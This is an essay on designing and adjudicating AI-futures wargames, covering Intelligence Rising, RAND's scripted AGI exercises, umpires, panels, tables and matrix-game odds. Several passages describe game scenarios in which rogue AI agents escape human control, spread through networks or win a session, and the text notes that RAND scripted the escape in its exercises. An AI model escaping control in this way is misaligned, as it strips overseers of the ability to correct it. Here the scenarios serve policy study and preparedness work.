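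Whether an attack succeeds depends largely on the facilitator. In the online game, a Chinese attack reduced Alphabet to one unit of talent, so Alphabet had only one die to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. If the facilitator had left Alphabet with five units, the same attack would have looked like a mistake. A designer could test how much the scoring encourages attacks by guaranteeing the runner-up its independence and a share of the victory. If players still attacked, fear or distrust of their rivals would be a more likely reason than the scoring.

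### What the rules leave out

A technology tree offers only the advances its designers included. If a team wanted to build AI by copying the structure of a human brain, the project wouldn't fit in either lane. Avin and colleagues found that some players happily invented products and organisations outside the research system, so a facilitator could allow the project, but would have to improvise its difficulty, benefits and effect on the rest of the tree.

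The tree also makes it hard for progress to stop. Under the two-success rule, a company with five dice fails three turns in a row about 10 percent of the time. Two such companies trying independently both fail all three turns about 1 percent of the time, so a six-year plateau is very rare, and it becomes rarer as companies gain talent. Someone who believes that AI may stall needs a separate rule. Before the game, the facilitator could secretly roll a die and close the fourth level on a 1 or 2. Players would still race towards it, and the group would see whether governments used the extra years to catch up.

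Combining researchers, data and computing power in one talent score similarly affects what can happen. When China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, American companies lose some talent and roll fewer dice. The facilitators report that such disruptions slow AI but don't stop it. Suppose a company has four units of researchers and four of chips, and a blockade removes three units of chips. If the units are added together, the company goes from eight dice to five, and its chance of two successes falls from 80 to 54 percent. If each die needs a unit of both, the company goes from four dice to one and can't get two successes. At a participant's request, the designers later created a separate rule for computing power.

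The stability score combines harms that have little in common. Mass unemployment and a naval clash might each lower the score by two points, and a successful jobs programme could then restore the points lost in the clash while the warships were still facing each other. The earlier version had an even broader score called "world chaos", which also covered the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality and climate change. A designer could use one score for order within countries and another for trust between them. This would add some bookkeeping, but scenario writers could then distinguish a world with riots from one on the brink of war.

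### Removing one rule and playing again

Patterns in Intelligence Rising can be traced to its rules only because those rules are written down. In a free-form game, the facilitator would keep the same assumptions in their head, and other people would find them much harder to examine. Avin and colleagues argue that a more constrained game gives a better chance of detecting patterns. CSER adds that fixed rules made sessions more consistent, helped a wider range of people take part and required less expertise from the facilitator.

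The core rules hardly changed over the 43 games, which makes the runs easier to compare. But because all the runs used the same core rules, comparing them can't show whether a result came from a rule or from the players. To find out, some groups would have to play without the rule.

Few wargames divide their players into treatment and control groups, and games often differ in presentation, players and adjudication, according to slides from the Project on Nuclear Gaming, a research group that developed a game called SIGNAL. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used SIGNAL to test whether the type of nuclear weapons available affects their use. The game has imaginary countries, no umpire and few random events. In 210 games players had only high-yield nuclear weapons, and in 216 they also had weapons with more tailored effects. The difference in nuclear use was not statistically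 significant, with or without the last round. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) discusses experimental wargames as a way to study how AI that advises commanders might affect a nuclear crisis.

A designer could test the slow-government pattern in the same way. In one version of Intelligence Rising, companies advance unless governments stop them, while in the other they need a government's approval before starting the third or fourth level. The designer assigns groups to the versions at random, keeps everything else the same, and decides beforehand what counts as governments falling behind, such as three or more unresolved concerns at the end of turn four. If governments fall behind equally often in both versions, the original rule probably isn't responsible. The facilitator's rulings could still cause the pattern, so each facilitator should run both versions.

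Smaller effects take more games to detect. If governments fall behind in 90 percent of ordinary games and 40 percent of the reversed ones, about 17 games of each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a drop from 90 to 70 percent would take about 70 games of each. Axios reports that an abbreviated version of Intelligence Rising takes about three hours, so even the smaller experiment, with 34 games, would take around 100 hours of play.

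The designer can check the research rules more easily without players, by writing a short computer program that follows them and assigns each team's talent at random, then running it a thousand times. If companies still reach the fourth level by turn six in most runs, the technology tree produces rapid progress even when no player has decided to race.

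## Deciding outcomes by umpire or by script

Suppose that the night before the American government is due to take over an AI company, the chief executive copies the company's best model to a data centre in Norway. Few rulebooks would cover this, but before the next turn the other players need to know whether the copy arrived, who noticed, and what Norway will do with it.

A facilitator or a panel of experts can decide the outcome of a move, or someone can look up the closest case in a table. The players can also argue over the outcome among themselves, as in a matrix game. In a scripted game, the organisers write the next turn before the players arrive, so nobody has to decide the outcome.

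### One facilitator

The facilitator asks the player acting as chief executive a question or two, considers what the other teams are doing, and announces a result, sometimes after setting odds and rolling a die. Turnitsa (2016) warns in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* that this free style of umpiring takes a lot of time and carries the familiar risk of bias.

Facilitators of AI-futures games rarely have much time. The four teams in Intelligence Rising produce eight policy actions a turn. If the facilitator has ten minutes to resolve them, each gets 75 seconds, with no time left for research. The AI Futures player who wished for more trustworthy rulings on creative plans was complaining about this kind of haste.

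Umpires in a hurry rely on what they already believe. An umpire who thinks intelligence agencies watch AI companies closely will have the copy intercepted, while one who thinks these companies leak constantly will let it through, and the story will then include a Norwegian AI programme. Both rulings are defensible, and the players will probably accept either.

The three Intelligence Rising facilitators whose games Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed ruled differently on nationalisation and on AI safety. If one facilitator requires two successful even-odds rolls to nationalise an American company and another requires only one, the success rate across their pooled games will fall somewhere between a quarter and a half, depending on how many games each ran. Sorting the 43 games by facilitator would be an easy way to see how many of the recurring patterns depend on who was in charge.

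In *Adjudication* (Naval War College Review, 2013), Stephen Downes-Martin argues that organisers wrongly treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are dominant players. An adjudicator acts on every team's move in every turn, and nobody at the table can outvote them. He thinks this mistake is a main reason common methods give unreliable results on novel problems, where there is little experience or data. His examples are information warfare and a regional nuclear conflict, but advanced AI fits the description at least as well.

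A bad ruling by a single facilitator is hard to spot because the story still makes sense. The signs are that players start asking what the facilitator would allow instead of announcing what they do, or give up on unusual plans. Over many sessions, one facilitator's games may also keep ending the same way.

### A panel of experts

A panel brings in more knowledge but also disagreements. In February 2022 about 40 wargamers met online to compare methods, and *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises the talks.

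Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the US Naval War College's wargaming department, described how its big games work. Players submit written orders. A panel of experts in another room sorts them by time and type of warfare, argues about what would happen, and sends each team a report containing only what that team would know. With two moves a day, the panel has about two hours per move. In one game, Global 14B, it received an average of 683 orders per move, or about one every ten and a half seconds. Sorting alone could take a third of the time.

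The players are usually unhappy with the panel's report, because they are experts too, have seen only part of the situation, and expected a different result. Pellegrino calls the resulting quarrel "SME-on-SME violence", after the military abbreviation for subject-matter expert. Some players decide that the game is unrealistic and stop taking it seriously. Pellegrino doesn't assume that the panel is right, since its members learned their work in peacetime and nobody has much experience of, for example, fighting off twenty bombers at sea.

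Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, argued that experts who debate and compromise can weigh likely outcomes much more robustly than dice alone. He also thought that better combat models do little to improve a game's story, because the biggest error comes from people's inability to predict their own future decisions. Even real decision makers may act differently in a crisis than they did in the game.

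Compromise can produce a scenario that nobody on the panel believes in, which matters particularly for AI. If half the panel expects a self-improving AI system to become superintelligent within months and the other half expects it to stall, they might settle on steady, moderate progress. It would be better to toss a coin between the two views and continue the game with the one that comes up. The group then explores a future that at least some experts find likely, and another group can explore the alternative.

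A panel's failure is at least obvious to everyone. Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School warned that experts who can't agree quickly can delay the game, and advised organisers to rehearse with the panel beforehand. Organisers who want careful rulings can also spread the game over several weeks. The Navy Warfare Development Command plays by email, giving players two weeks to write a move and umpires two weeks to resolve it. A four-move game takes about sixteen weeks at that rate, so few AI lab directors or ministers would finish one.

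### Fixed tables

With a table, the umpire finds the row that matches the action, adjusts for circumstances and reads off the result or rolls for it. Turnitsa's example is a naval gun that fires 100 rounds, each with a 25 percent chance of hitting. If the table doesn't use dice, the umpire records 25 hits. Using a table can be very quick, but detail slows it down. In the US Army's futures games, a turn has ten steps and takes around six hours.

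The same table applies to every team, and players can study it beforehand. In Halsey Alfa, a Naval War College programme in which student officers repeatedly fight the same few scenarios, both sides can see most of the tables. The figures in the tables come from real operations, exercises, intelligence assessments and earlier student games. Even there, according to the programme's technical director, Craig Koerner, nobody knows how to model an overloaded headquarters that overlooks a vulnerable unit.

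No comparable data exists for most of what happens in an AI-futures game. Someone could count how often companies have lost trade secrets, but no government has ever had to recover a stolen superintelligence. The chief executive's trip to Norway would therefore have to go under an existing heading, such as espionage, and the table might give the result of a hacking attempt without accounting for the Norwegian government. Players also tend to stick to moves that the table covers, since they know what those moves are worth.

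False precision is more dangerous than absurd results, which are easy to spot and trace to a particular row that the designer can then correct. Appleget observed that spreadsheet models look more exact than other methods. A 37 percent chance of a successful AI coup sounds like a research finding even if the designer made it up.

How much detail a table needs depends on the game's purpose. Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory said that games meant to discover or explore ideas need only plausible outcomes, while games meant to test a specific proposal need very detailed adjudication. AI-futures games are mostly exploratory, so a rough table that the umpire may overrule is usually enough.

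### When controllers override the players

The best-known dispute over umpires concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side couldn't intercept them, then attacked its fleet with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 ships in the simulation. The controllers refloated the ships and later restricted how he could use his air defences and other weapons. Van Riper stepped down as commander and complained publicly that the exercise had become scripted.

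Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, denied rigging it. Its defenders argued that thousands of troops had come to test new equipment and methods on a fixed schedule, and that stopping after the first defeat would have wasted the remaining days. That is a good reason to refloat the ships, but not to treat the eventual American victory as evidence that the new methods would beat an unrestricted opponent. The command later acknowledged in its own report that the restrictions had left the ending scripted.

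If a rogue AI wins in the first hour of a four-hour session, the facilitator has to decide whether to end the session or restart the game. Restarting is reasonable as long as the write-up reports the early defeat as one result and the rest of the session as a second game.

Controllers can also change a story without meaning to. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, studied records of American Cold War games and told the 2022 forum that senior policymakers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons in those games. In one of the few games where players did use nuclear weapons, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, and the controllers carried it out without asking the team again. An attendee at the forum objected that a contingent order is much easier to draft than to give. Players in AI-futures games write similar orders, such as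 "if China is about to reach superintelligence, bomb its data centres". Before carrying one out, the facilitator should ask the player whether the order stands.

### RAND's exercises and the prewritten second turn

RAND avoids most of these problems by not letting the players' decisions affect the plot. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier exercise using its "Day After" method, in which senior officials and telecommunications executives worked through an invented cyber crisis. RAND had previously used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the current AGI series over about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

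In the cyberattack exercise, the facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the president's committee together. An expert briefs the players and answers questions. The players discuss what the government should aim for, consider options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and agree on their advice. Then an expert reads out the second briefing, and the players repeat the process. At the end, they look back at their first decisions. Notetakers record the whole discussion.

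The second briefing is written in advance, so adjudication takes no time, but nothing the players recommend in the first hour can succeed. Even if they isolate every suspect data centre, the agents still spread around the world. The European exercises remove a good option in the same way. In the first turn, the government can put pressure on the company behind a dangerous model. In the second, a rival appears with an open model, so pressure on the first company no longer solves the problem. Players will notice the script if the second briefing describes something they thought they had prevented. An organiser could make this less likely by writing two or three versions of the second turn and using the one that best fits the group's decisions.

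RAND published reports on two of these scenarios in October 2025 and two more in 2026. The first was *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

| Report | Runs | Crisis written by RAND and its partners | What players asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predd and colleagues | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then an American company says it has AGI and asks for government support | Ways to check technical claims, a framework for working with AI companies |
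| Smith and colleagues | 4 | An unexplained cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | Fast analysis of AI models, targeted shutdowns, backup systems, a response plan |
| Shenk and colleagues | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of who is acquiring such weapons |
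| Shamir and colleagues | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then a rival's open model appears with few safeguards | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent testing of AI models |

The third column of the table comes from the exercise writers and the fourth from the players. AI agents escaped human control in all four runs of the cyberattack exercise, but RAND's team had chosen to "lean into" that risk when it wrote the plot, so the runs are no evidence that AI agents are likely to escape.

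Some of the requests also follow from the briefing. The European officials had no trustworthy way to assess the dangerous model, so they had to rely on its developer's account. They sensibly concluded that governments need to be able to test models independently, but the exercise left them little room to conclude anything else.

Disagreements between players are more informative, because everyone at the table has heard the same briefing. In Two Moonshots, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. How aggressive players were also depended on how they defined AGI and whether they thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage. A government that wants to prepare for such a crisis could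 try to settle these questions now, since it might not have time to argue about them later.

The cyberattack exercise produced a similar split over who was to blame. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and might require moving forces to the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players would want China in a broad coalition against them, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. It would be hard to prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so the groups looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

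In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance. Players in two groups disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people might smash equipment that the government needed. Someone in one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone network, so the committee might not be able to coordinate any of its plans, a practical objection that a lone author can easily miss.

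RAND's staff compiled even the lists of what players wanted. Notetakers recorded needs implied in discussion as well as those players stated, and analysts later decided which mattered most. If a player asks which robots the government can switch off, an analyst may write down that the government needs to be able to switch robots off. RAND also wrote the options that the fictional staffs presented and changed them slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion.

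The choice of players matters too. Most players in the cyberattack exercise were analysts. The team looked for officials first in offices that dealt with AI policy, then in agencies that AGI might affect and among people earlier invitees had recommended. Such a group will probably take a warning about rogue AI more seriously than an ordinary cabinet would.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the exercise again with some of the requested tools already in place, such as a way to trace the attack quickly. This would show much better than the groups' requests did whether the tools help. If groups that can trace the attack still can't agree on a response, faster tracing may be less useful than the first four groups thought.

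### Making rulings easier to check

A facilitator can explain a ruling in a written note of a sentence or two. For the Norwegian copy, the note might give a 40 percent chance of success, because the chief executive holds the access keys but the government is already watching the company's network. The Navy Warfare Development Command does something similar on a larger scale. A lead adjudicator reviews the decisions, and the umpires tell players which assumptions and documents they relied on. Writing notes will slow a four-hour session a little, so it makes sense to write them only for rulings that change the direction of the story.

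The umpire should preferably be someone who didn't design the game. A designer who planned for a race between companies may rule against a truce without noticing the bias, because truces weren't supposed to last in that plan. An outsider will know the rules less well, but the designer can answer questions about them without commenting on what would happen in the world.

Players need a way to object that doesn't stop play. Each could have a few slips of paper for writing "this wouldn't happen" and a reason, and the facilitator could collect them at the end of the turn. If six of eight players object to the same ruling, that ruling should at least carry a warning in the written scenario. Burns and colleagues suggest surveys after each move for games about deterrence. From the answers, the umpire can also learn whether a team meant its action as a threat or a reassurance before deciding how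 its rival reacts.

The most informative check is to put the same action to several umpires. After the session, the organiser picks the three or four rulings that mattered most, describes the situation before each one to five people who don't know how the story ended, and asks them for odds. If the facilitator gave the Norwegian copy a 40 percent chance and the other estimates fall between 30 and 50, the ruling was at least conventional, although people in the same profession can all make the same mistake. If the estimates range from 5 to 90, everything that followed in Norway depends on one person's opinion, and the organiser should say so in the scenario.

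Scripted exercises need a different check because their outcomes are decided before play begins. Before the second briefing, the organiser can ask players to write down what they expect their decisions to have led to. If most of them expect the attack to be over by then, the authors should explain in their report why it wasn't.

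## Deciding outcomes by argument: how a matrix game is run

In a matrix game, players argue over an action before anyone decides its outcome. The three main families of AI-futures games don't work this way, so most experience with the method comes from military and security planning.

Chris Engle dates his invention of the matrix game to 1988, a little earlier than the Australian Defence Force does. *Free Engle Matrix Games* gives a short version of the rules. Players start with a problem and say what happens next. Anyone who dislikes a statement can demand a roll of two six-sided dice. If the total is 7 or more, the event happens and nobody can alter it. Otherwise, it doesn't happen and can't happen later in the game. In a common longer form, a player states an action, its result and three reasons for it, and a referee sets the score needed.

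The "matrix" is the scenario, meaning the information players have about the game's world. Balagan's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games* treats every argument that has succeeded so far as part of the matrix, because later players can build on those arguments.

Tom Mouat's *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020) has a fuller procedure for professional use. Mouat, a British army major, has been running these games since 1988.

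### Sending inspectors into a rival's data centres

Suppose six people play the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI company in each country, the European Union and a Gulf state that hosts data centres. Each turn represents six months. Mouat recommends six to eight roles and at least six turns of no more than half an hour, so that players have to live with their earlier decisions.

Each player first reads a one-page briefing written from their role's point of view. Mouat compiles these from material the real actor has published, so a briefing for China would draw on Chinese government statements. This may slightly reduce how much Western players guess about China. The players then write their own objectives, including at least one set four or five years ahead.

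Washington's player wants inspectors to count the AI chips in China's data centres. She can't just argue that Beijing agrees, because Beijing's player is in the room and she can ask him. They talk between turns, and he agrees, provided Chinese inspectors get the same access in the United States.

On her turn, a player states an action with a result that everyone can check, such as American inspectors starting work at China's three largest AI data centres and finishing a count of the chips within six months. She can't also tighten export controls that turn. Players get only one action per turn because their choice shows what they consider most urgent.

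She gives three reasons why it would work: Beijing has agreed to it, Beijing would lose its own access to American sites if it stalled, and inspectors can count chips without seeing the AI models that run on them. She adds that Beijing has given its word, but the facilitator doesn't count this because it repeats the first reason.

The Chinese company's player objects that its security staff can delay foreign visitors for months with background checks. The European player says that the United States has too few qualified inspectors. The American company's player points out that China could move its best chips elsewhere before the inspectors arrive. The facilitator counts the first two objections but not the third, which concerns how useful the inspection would be. Mouat treats such an objection as a sign that the player accepts the action, and moves the discussion on to the quality of the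 result.

With three reasons for and two against, the net of one in favour adds 1 to the roll. The facilitator could have counted an overwhelming reason twice, or several weak ones as one. Washington's player now needs a 6 or higher on the dice instead of a 7, which gives her a 72 percent chance. If she spent this turn training inspectors, she would remove an objection and raise her chance next turn to 83 percent, but Beijing might have changed its mind by then.

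She rolls a 4 and a 2, which is just enough. The facilitator announces that the inspectors got in after months of delays and finished the count in the final week. With a double six, the staff might have cooperated fully. If the roll had failed, the facilitator could have used one of the objections and announced that the inspectors were still waiting for their background checks.

The completed count is now an established fact in the game, and the facilitator writes it on a card for everyone to see. The Chinese company's player can cite it on her turn as a reason foreign investors would return, since outsiders have checked the company's machines. She can't claim that the inspectors also approved its software, because nobody has argued for that.

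Beijing's player could have prepared for this. Mouat lets players give the facilitator a secret written argument if it concerns misdirection, for example that one of the three data centres is a decoy. The facilitator would judge it when the inspectors arrived. Mouat keeps such arguments rare because too many slow the game down.

### The odds on two dice

An action with no net reason for or against it succeeds if two dice total 7 or more. This happens in 21 of the 36 equally likely rolls, or 58 percent of the time.

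| Reasons for minus reasons against | Score needed on the dice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 4 | 92% |
| +2 | 5 | 83% |
| +1 | 6 | 72% |
| 0 | 7 | 58% |
| −1 | 8 | 42% |
| −2 | 9 | 28% |
| −3 | 10 | 17% |

Reasons differ in how much they change the chance of success. The first net reason in favour adds 14 percentage points and the third adds only 8, while the first net reason against removes 17. A player who already has two good reasons will usually gain more by objecting to a rival's plan than by adding a third.

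Mouat calls the 8 percentage points above an even chance a "narrative bias" and accepts it because it keeps the story moving. Facilitators who want a true 50 percent can use dice of two colours and count only half of the sevens as successes.

This bias makes the scenario more eventful. Six players over six turns make 36 arguments, and at a 58 percent success rate about 21 of them become facts. In the inspection game, which covers three years, that is one important event every seven or eight weeks. Events would probably be more frequent in practice, because arguments that nobody challenges succeed automatically. Players can block each other's plans, but they can't easily produce a quiet year, so the written scenario will be full of events even if everyone at the table expects AI to change the world slowly.

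Facilitators also need a rule for arguments that contradict each other. Suppose the American and Chinese companies both claim, in the same turn, to have built AGI first. Under Mouat's rules, the first player to argue successfully wins the claim, so the most important fact in an AI scenario could depend on the seating order. Mouat suggests dealing numbered cards to randomise the order if this causes trouble. Under Engle's oldest rules, both players roll for their own claim, anyone who fails drops out, and the last one left wins. The campaign rules of Balagan's *Engle Matrix Game* cancel directly conflicting results, so neither company would be first.

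### Five likely steps can make an unlikely story

Suppose the inspection is the first of five steps. The inspectors get in, their count proves accurate, Congress pays for a permanent inspectorate, the inspectorate finds a hidden data centre, and the discovery persuades other countries to join. The facilitator gives each step a 72 percent chance if the previous steps have happened.

The chance that all five steps succeed is 0.72 to the fifth power, or about 20 percent. Each step was likely and had sensible reasons behind it, so the players may well remember the whole story as likely, even though at least one step would fail in four games out of five. Each step would need an 87 percent chance of success to give the full sequence an even chance, and two net reasons aren't enough for that.

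Success at one step may make later steps more likely. If Beijing admits the inspectors, for example, it is probably more serious about the agreement than the players knew. Mouat gives a bonus to arguments that build on earlier successes. If each of the last four steps gets a one-point bonus, its chance of success rises to 83 percent, and the whole sequence happens about 35 percent of the time.

Second attempts make a larger difference. Under Engle's short rules, a failed event is impossible for the rest of the game, so the sequence stays at 20 percent. If players may retry each failed step once at the original odds, each step has a 92 percent chance of success, and the full sequence of five has a 67 percent chance. International inspection can therefore seem unlikely or likely depending on the rule about second attempts, which hardly anyone reading the scenario would think to ask about.

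The same arithmetic applies to theft. In Mouat's games, reaching a secret or well-protected object takes up to three successful arguments, as does completing a big project. He sets the limit at three because anything longer would take over the game. If stealing an AI model takes three arguments, each with a 58 percent chance of success, a thief who gets one attempt at each will succeed 20 percent of the time. If it takes only two, the thief will succeed 34 percent of the time.

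### Umpires, cards and votes

Mouat used to judge the reasons himself, taking account of the general feeling in the room. For policy and analytical games, he now recommends that everyone present, including people without a role, privately choose a card showing a probability, then reveal it at the same time as the others. He bases this on research showing that crowds tend to judge well when their members have different information and don't copy one another.

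Suppose seven people judge the inspection and choose cards marked 90, 70, 70, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent. The most common answer and the middle one are both 70, but the average is 56. Mouat prefers to use the most common or the middle answer because both are quicker to find than the average. But the person who chose 10 percent may be the only one who has tried to get a foreign engineer into a Chinese data centre, and that card has no effect on the most common answer. Mouat therefore allows a quick discussion of extreme estimates.

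Some participants refuse to roll dice, which they associate with children's games. Mouat thinks they are wrong, because dice represent risk, but he keeps voting methods ready for them. In a show of hands on the inspection, four of the seven would probably vote yes, and the inspectors would then be certain to get in. If the group voted the same way on every step, a story that happens in 20 percent of games with dice would happen in every game, because voting produces the future that most members already expect.

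A third voting card, "I'm not sure", recovers some of the lost information. If the inspection passes narrowly and hardly anyone is unsure, the facilitator can treat it as a divisive policy and let opponents exploit the backlash in a later turn. If many are unsure, the public in the game probably doesn't care much either way.

Many actions can have more than two outcomes. The website OpAnalytics describes games in which the umpire assigns a probability to each outcome before rolling the dice. The inspectors might have a 20 percent chance of full access, a 50 percent chance of getting into one site and a 30 percent chance of being turned away.

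| Method | Who sets the odds | Role of chance | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umpire's decision | The umpire, after hearing the reasons | Optional | Players may feel that the result was scripted |
| Consensus | The whole group, by discussion | Optional | It can take a long time |
| Counted reasons | The facilitator | Two dice | Players pad their case with weak reasons |
| Probability cards | Everyone present, in private | Dice | Competitive players may favour their own side |
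| Voting | The majority | None | Unlikely events never happen |
| Several outcomes | The umpire | Dice | The umpire has to think of the outcomes quickly |

Organisers can mix these methods. Mouat would ask an expert panel a technical question, such as whether inspectors could tell that someone had tampered with a chip. He wouldn't ask it whether Beijing would expel the inspectors, because he believes role-play predicts such decisions better than experts do.

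### What defence researchers found

The closest thing to an experiment comes from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. *Composing Effective Environments for Concept Exploration in a Multi-Agency Context* (Mitchard and Ng, 2010) describes two parallel games with the same scenario and roles. Officials from several government departments played the Australian planners in one game, and senior military planners played them in the other. The games diverged very quickly. The officials looked for common ground with other players, while the military team's game became confrontational. The officials' plan contained 24 tasks and the military plan 13, but the military plan required more coordination between agencies.

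An AI game could plausibly produce a similar difference if generals played Washington at one table and diplomats at another. But each team in the study played only once, so the difference between them may partly reflect luck or rulings. Mitchard and Ng found adjudication difficult and "sometimes arbitrary", and had trouble stopping their expert advisers from feeding ideas to the players. They recommend matrix games mainly for education and don't advocate them for prediction.

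Canadian researchers used the Australian method to plan marine security for the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver. *Matrix Game Methodology* (Zegers, 2011) reports on three games, with 22, 9 and 56 participants. The first identified 50 critical issues, and participants said the games helped them understand one another's powers and responsibilities. But nobody played an adversary. The organisers introduced problems for the agencies to discuss, so the games resembled RAND's exercises more than the contest over inspectors. Zegers thought the largest game had probably reached the limit of what people could work out around a table, and recommended live exercises for finer questions of timing.

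A more typical matrix game is ISIS Crisis, designed by Mouat and Rex Brynen of McGill University. According to Nerdist's *Can Gaming Improve Strategic Military Planning?*, Canada's defence research agency tried it in late 2014. VICE News reports that six teams played Islamic State, the Iraqi government, the Kurds, Sunni militias, Iran and the United States. The Iraqi government tried and failed to upgrade its air force, and Islamic State smuggled a chemical weapon into Mosul. In one version, an Iraqi offensive against Fallujah collapsed despite American air support. Almost all the players liked the game, and the agency thought it had produced useful observations.

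Some of the Iraqi failures may have come from the rules. Mouat explains that arguments involving Iraqi government decisions in ISIS Crisis take a penalty of 1 until someone successfully argues for reform. This lowers a 58 percent chance of success to 42 percent. The designers had good reason to think the government was incompetent, but the failures players saw partly reflected that opinion. If a designer gave Congress the same penalty in an AI game, AI regulation would often fail too.

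The harshest assessment of matrix games comes from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, which uses them often. *Beyond the Matrix*, its 2023 presentation, warns that play can proceed on false assumptions because players and umpires are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. Umpires judge similar actions differently, even within one game, and often leave poor records of why. Dstl also thinks that probability cards can reinforce groupthink. This would be a serious problem in a game played by people who work on AI safety, since their private estimates aren't very independent if they have all read the same papers.

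Dstl describes its game *CONTESTED* as a matrix game with rigid adjudication. Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet gives the chances and likely effects of each. Experts review the figures before play, so the umpire doesn't have to invent them under pressure. In an AI game, the booklet would have the same weaknesses as any fixed table, and players would lose some of the freedom that makes matrix games attractive.

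Dstl's criticisms come from experience of designing, playing and watching matrix games, and it says that well-designed ones can avoid many of the problems. Mitchard and Ng compared planning teams, not ways of adjudicating. An organiser could compare methods directly by writing down 20 arguments from finished games, with all the reasons for and against, and giving them to several groups that use different methods. If using cards and counting reasons produced similar odds, the choice between them would matter much less than their supporters think.

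### How long to argue

Burns and colleagues summarise a talk that Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA gave to the 2022 wargaming forum, "Leaving the Matrix Behind". He thought matrix games were most useful with few players and an exploratory topic, when nobody knows what a proper model would contain. An AI-futures game meets both conditions. He complained that players submit actions on mismatched scales or without enough detail, mostly because they don't know enough about the subject.

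His case for expert debate over dice alone is strong against a game in which dice alone determine the outcome, but in Mouat's procedure people set the odds and the dice only select a result. If experts agree that the inspection has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, they still need some way to decide whether it fails this time.

The two men differ more over how much discussion is useful. Mouat cuts it short because he thinks too much talk lets the loudest people shape everyone's judgement. When a senior officer wants to pursue a valuable debate, Mouat advises the facilitator to make a note and move on. His argument predates Sepinsky's talk, but it is probably the best defence of the faster method.

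In a matrix game about AI, the right amount of discussion depends on what each player knows. If one player knows that inspectors can't identify certain chips without opening the machines, the others need to hear it, and explaining it may take more than a one-sentence objection. After that, more discussion will mostly help players who enjoy arguing. A facilitator can allow technical questions first and then ask for private estimates, without debating them.

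### Reasons on record, and people who argue badly

The reasons for an outcome are much easier to find in a matrix game than when an umpire rules without explanation. Mitchard and Ng had players write down which earlier facts supported each action, so analysts could trace a late result back through the game. If the inspections eventually led to a treaty, a reader could find the argument about chip counts that the treaty depended on and decide whether to believe it.

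Players also come up with events that a fixed list would miss, because they can argue about things they don't control. Mouat gives the example of a player who argues that an opponent's troops have low morale because they haven't been paid. Beijing's player can't give orders to researchers at the American company, but he could likewise argue that they refuse to work on a military contract, and explain why.

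At the end of each turn, the facilitator invites the group to suggest further consequences. After the inspection, someone might propose that smaller countries demand their own inspectors, or that smugglers start charging more for chips that aren't on any list. Mouat sometimes assigns an experienced participant to argue for unintended consequences, which stops the players from focusing only on their own plans.

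A matrix game can still only produce outcomes that somebody thinks of and defends. Dstl found that games drift towards the subjects players know best, and Mouat found that they drift towards whatever is physically on the table. If the map shows only chips and missiles, few players will think of courts or trade unions. The person playing the AI can only use plans that a human can explain, even if the AI is supposed to be a superintelligence.

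Slow trends are also easy to miss, because players don't want to use their only action on something gradual. The cost of running AI systems could fall steadily for three years without anyone mentioning it. Mouat's rules can solve this because they allow a role to be an earthquake or an abstract idea. Someone could play the falling cost of AI, and argue each turn for what schools, criminals or small countries can now afford to do.

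Giving every role one action creates a different distortion. In Mouat's example, a game about the Baltic that lists every country separately gives Russia one action against seven. An AI game with separate players for Washington, Brussels, London, Tokyo and Seoul would leave Beijing similarly outnumbered. Combining allies into one role corrects the imbalance but hides their disagreements, unless two players share the role and must agree before acting.

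Finally, poor public speakers are at a disadvantage. George Mason University's *Game Rules Kaliningrad 2018* (2018) tells players that their effectiveness depends largely on "substantive and clearly articulated arguments", among other skills. Dstl warns that matrix games reward confidence and can be hostile to newcomers and people who are less sure of themselves. Mouat adds that they may disadvantage players less fluent in the language of the game. A Chinese engineer arguing in English against an American lawyer could be right about the data centres and still lose the argument. Players could write their reasons on cards for the facilitator to read aloud, all in the same voice. To find out how much delivery matters, an organiser could have an actor read identical reasons fluently to one group and haltingly to another, then compare the odds they give.

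## Using language models as players and umpires

Players and umpires in seminar and matrix games work almost entirely in words, so a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can do any of their jobs. In the game about American inspectors in China's data centres, a model could play Beijing or advise the person who does. It could also write an event between turns, such as a leaked video from one of the sites, or weigh the players' arguments and set the odds. If models do all of these jobs, a game can run overnight without people.

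### How Snow Globe plays a game

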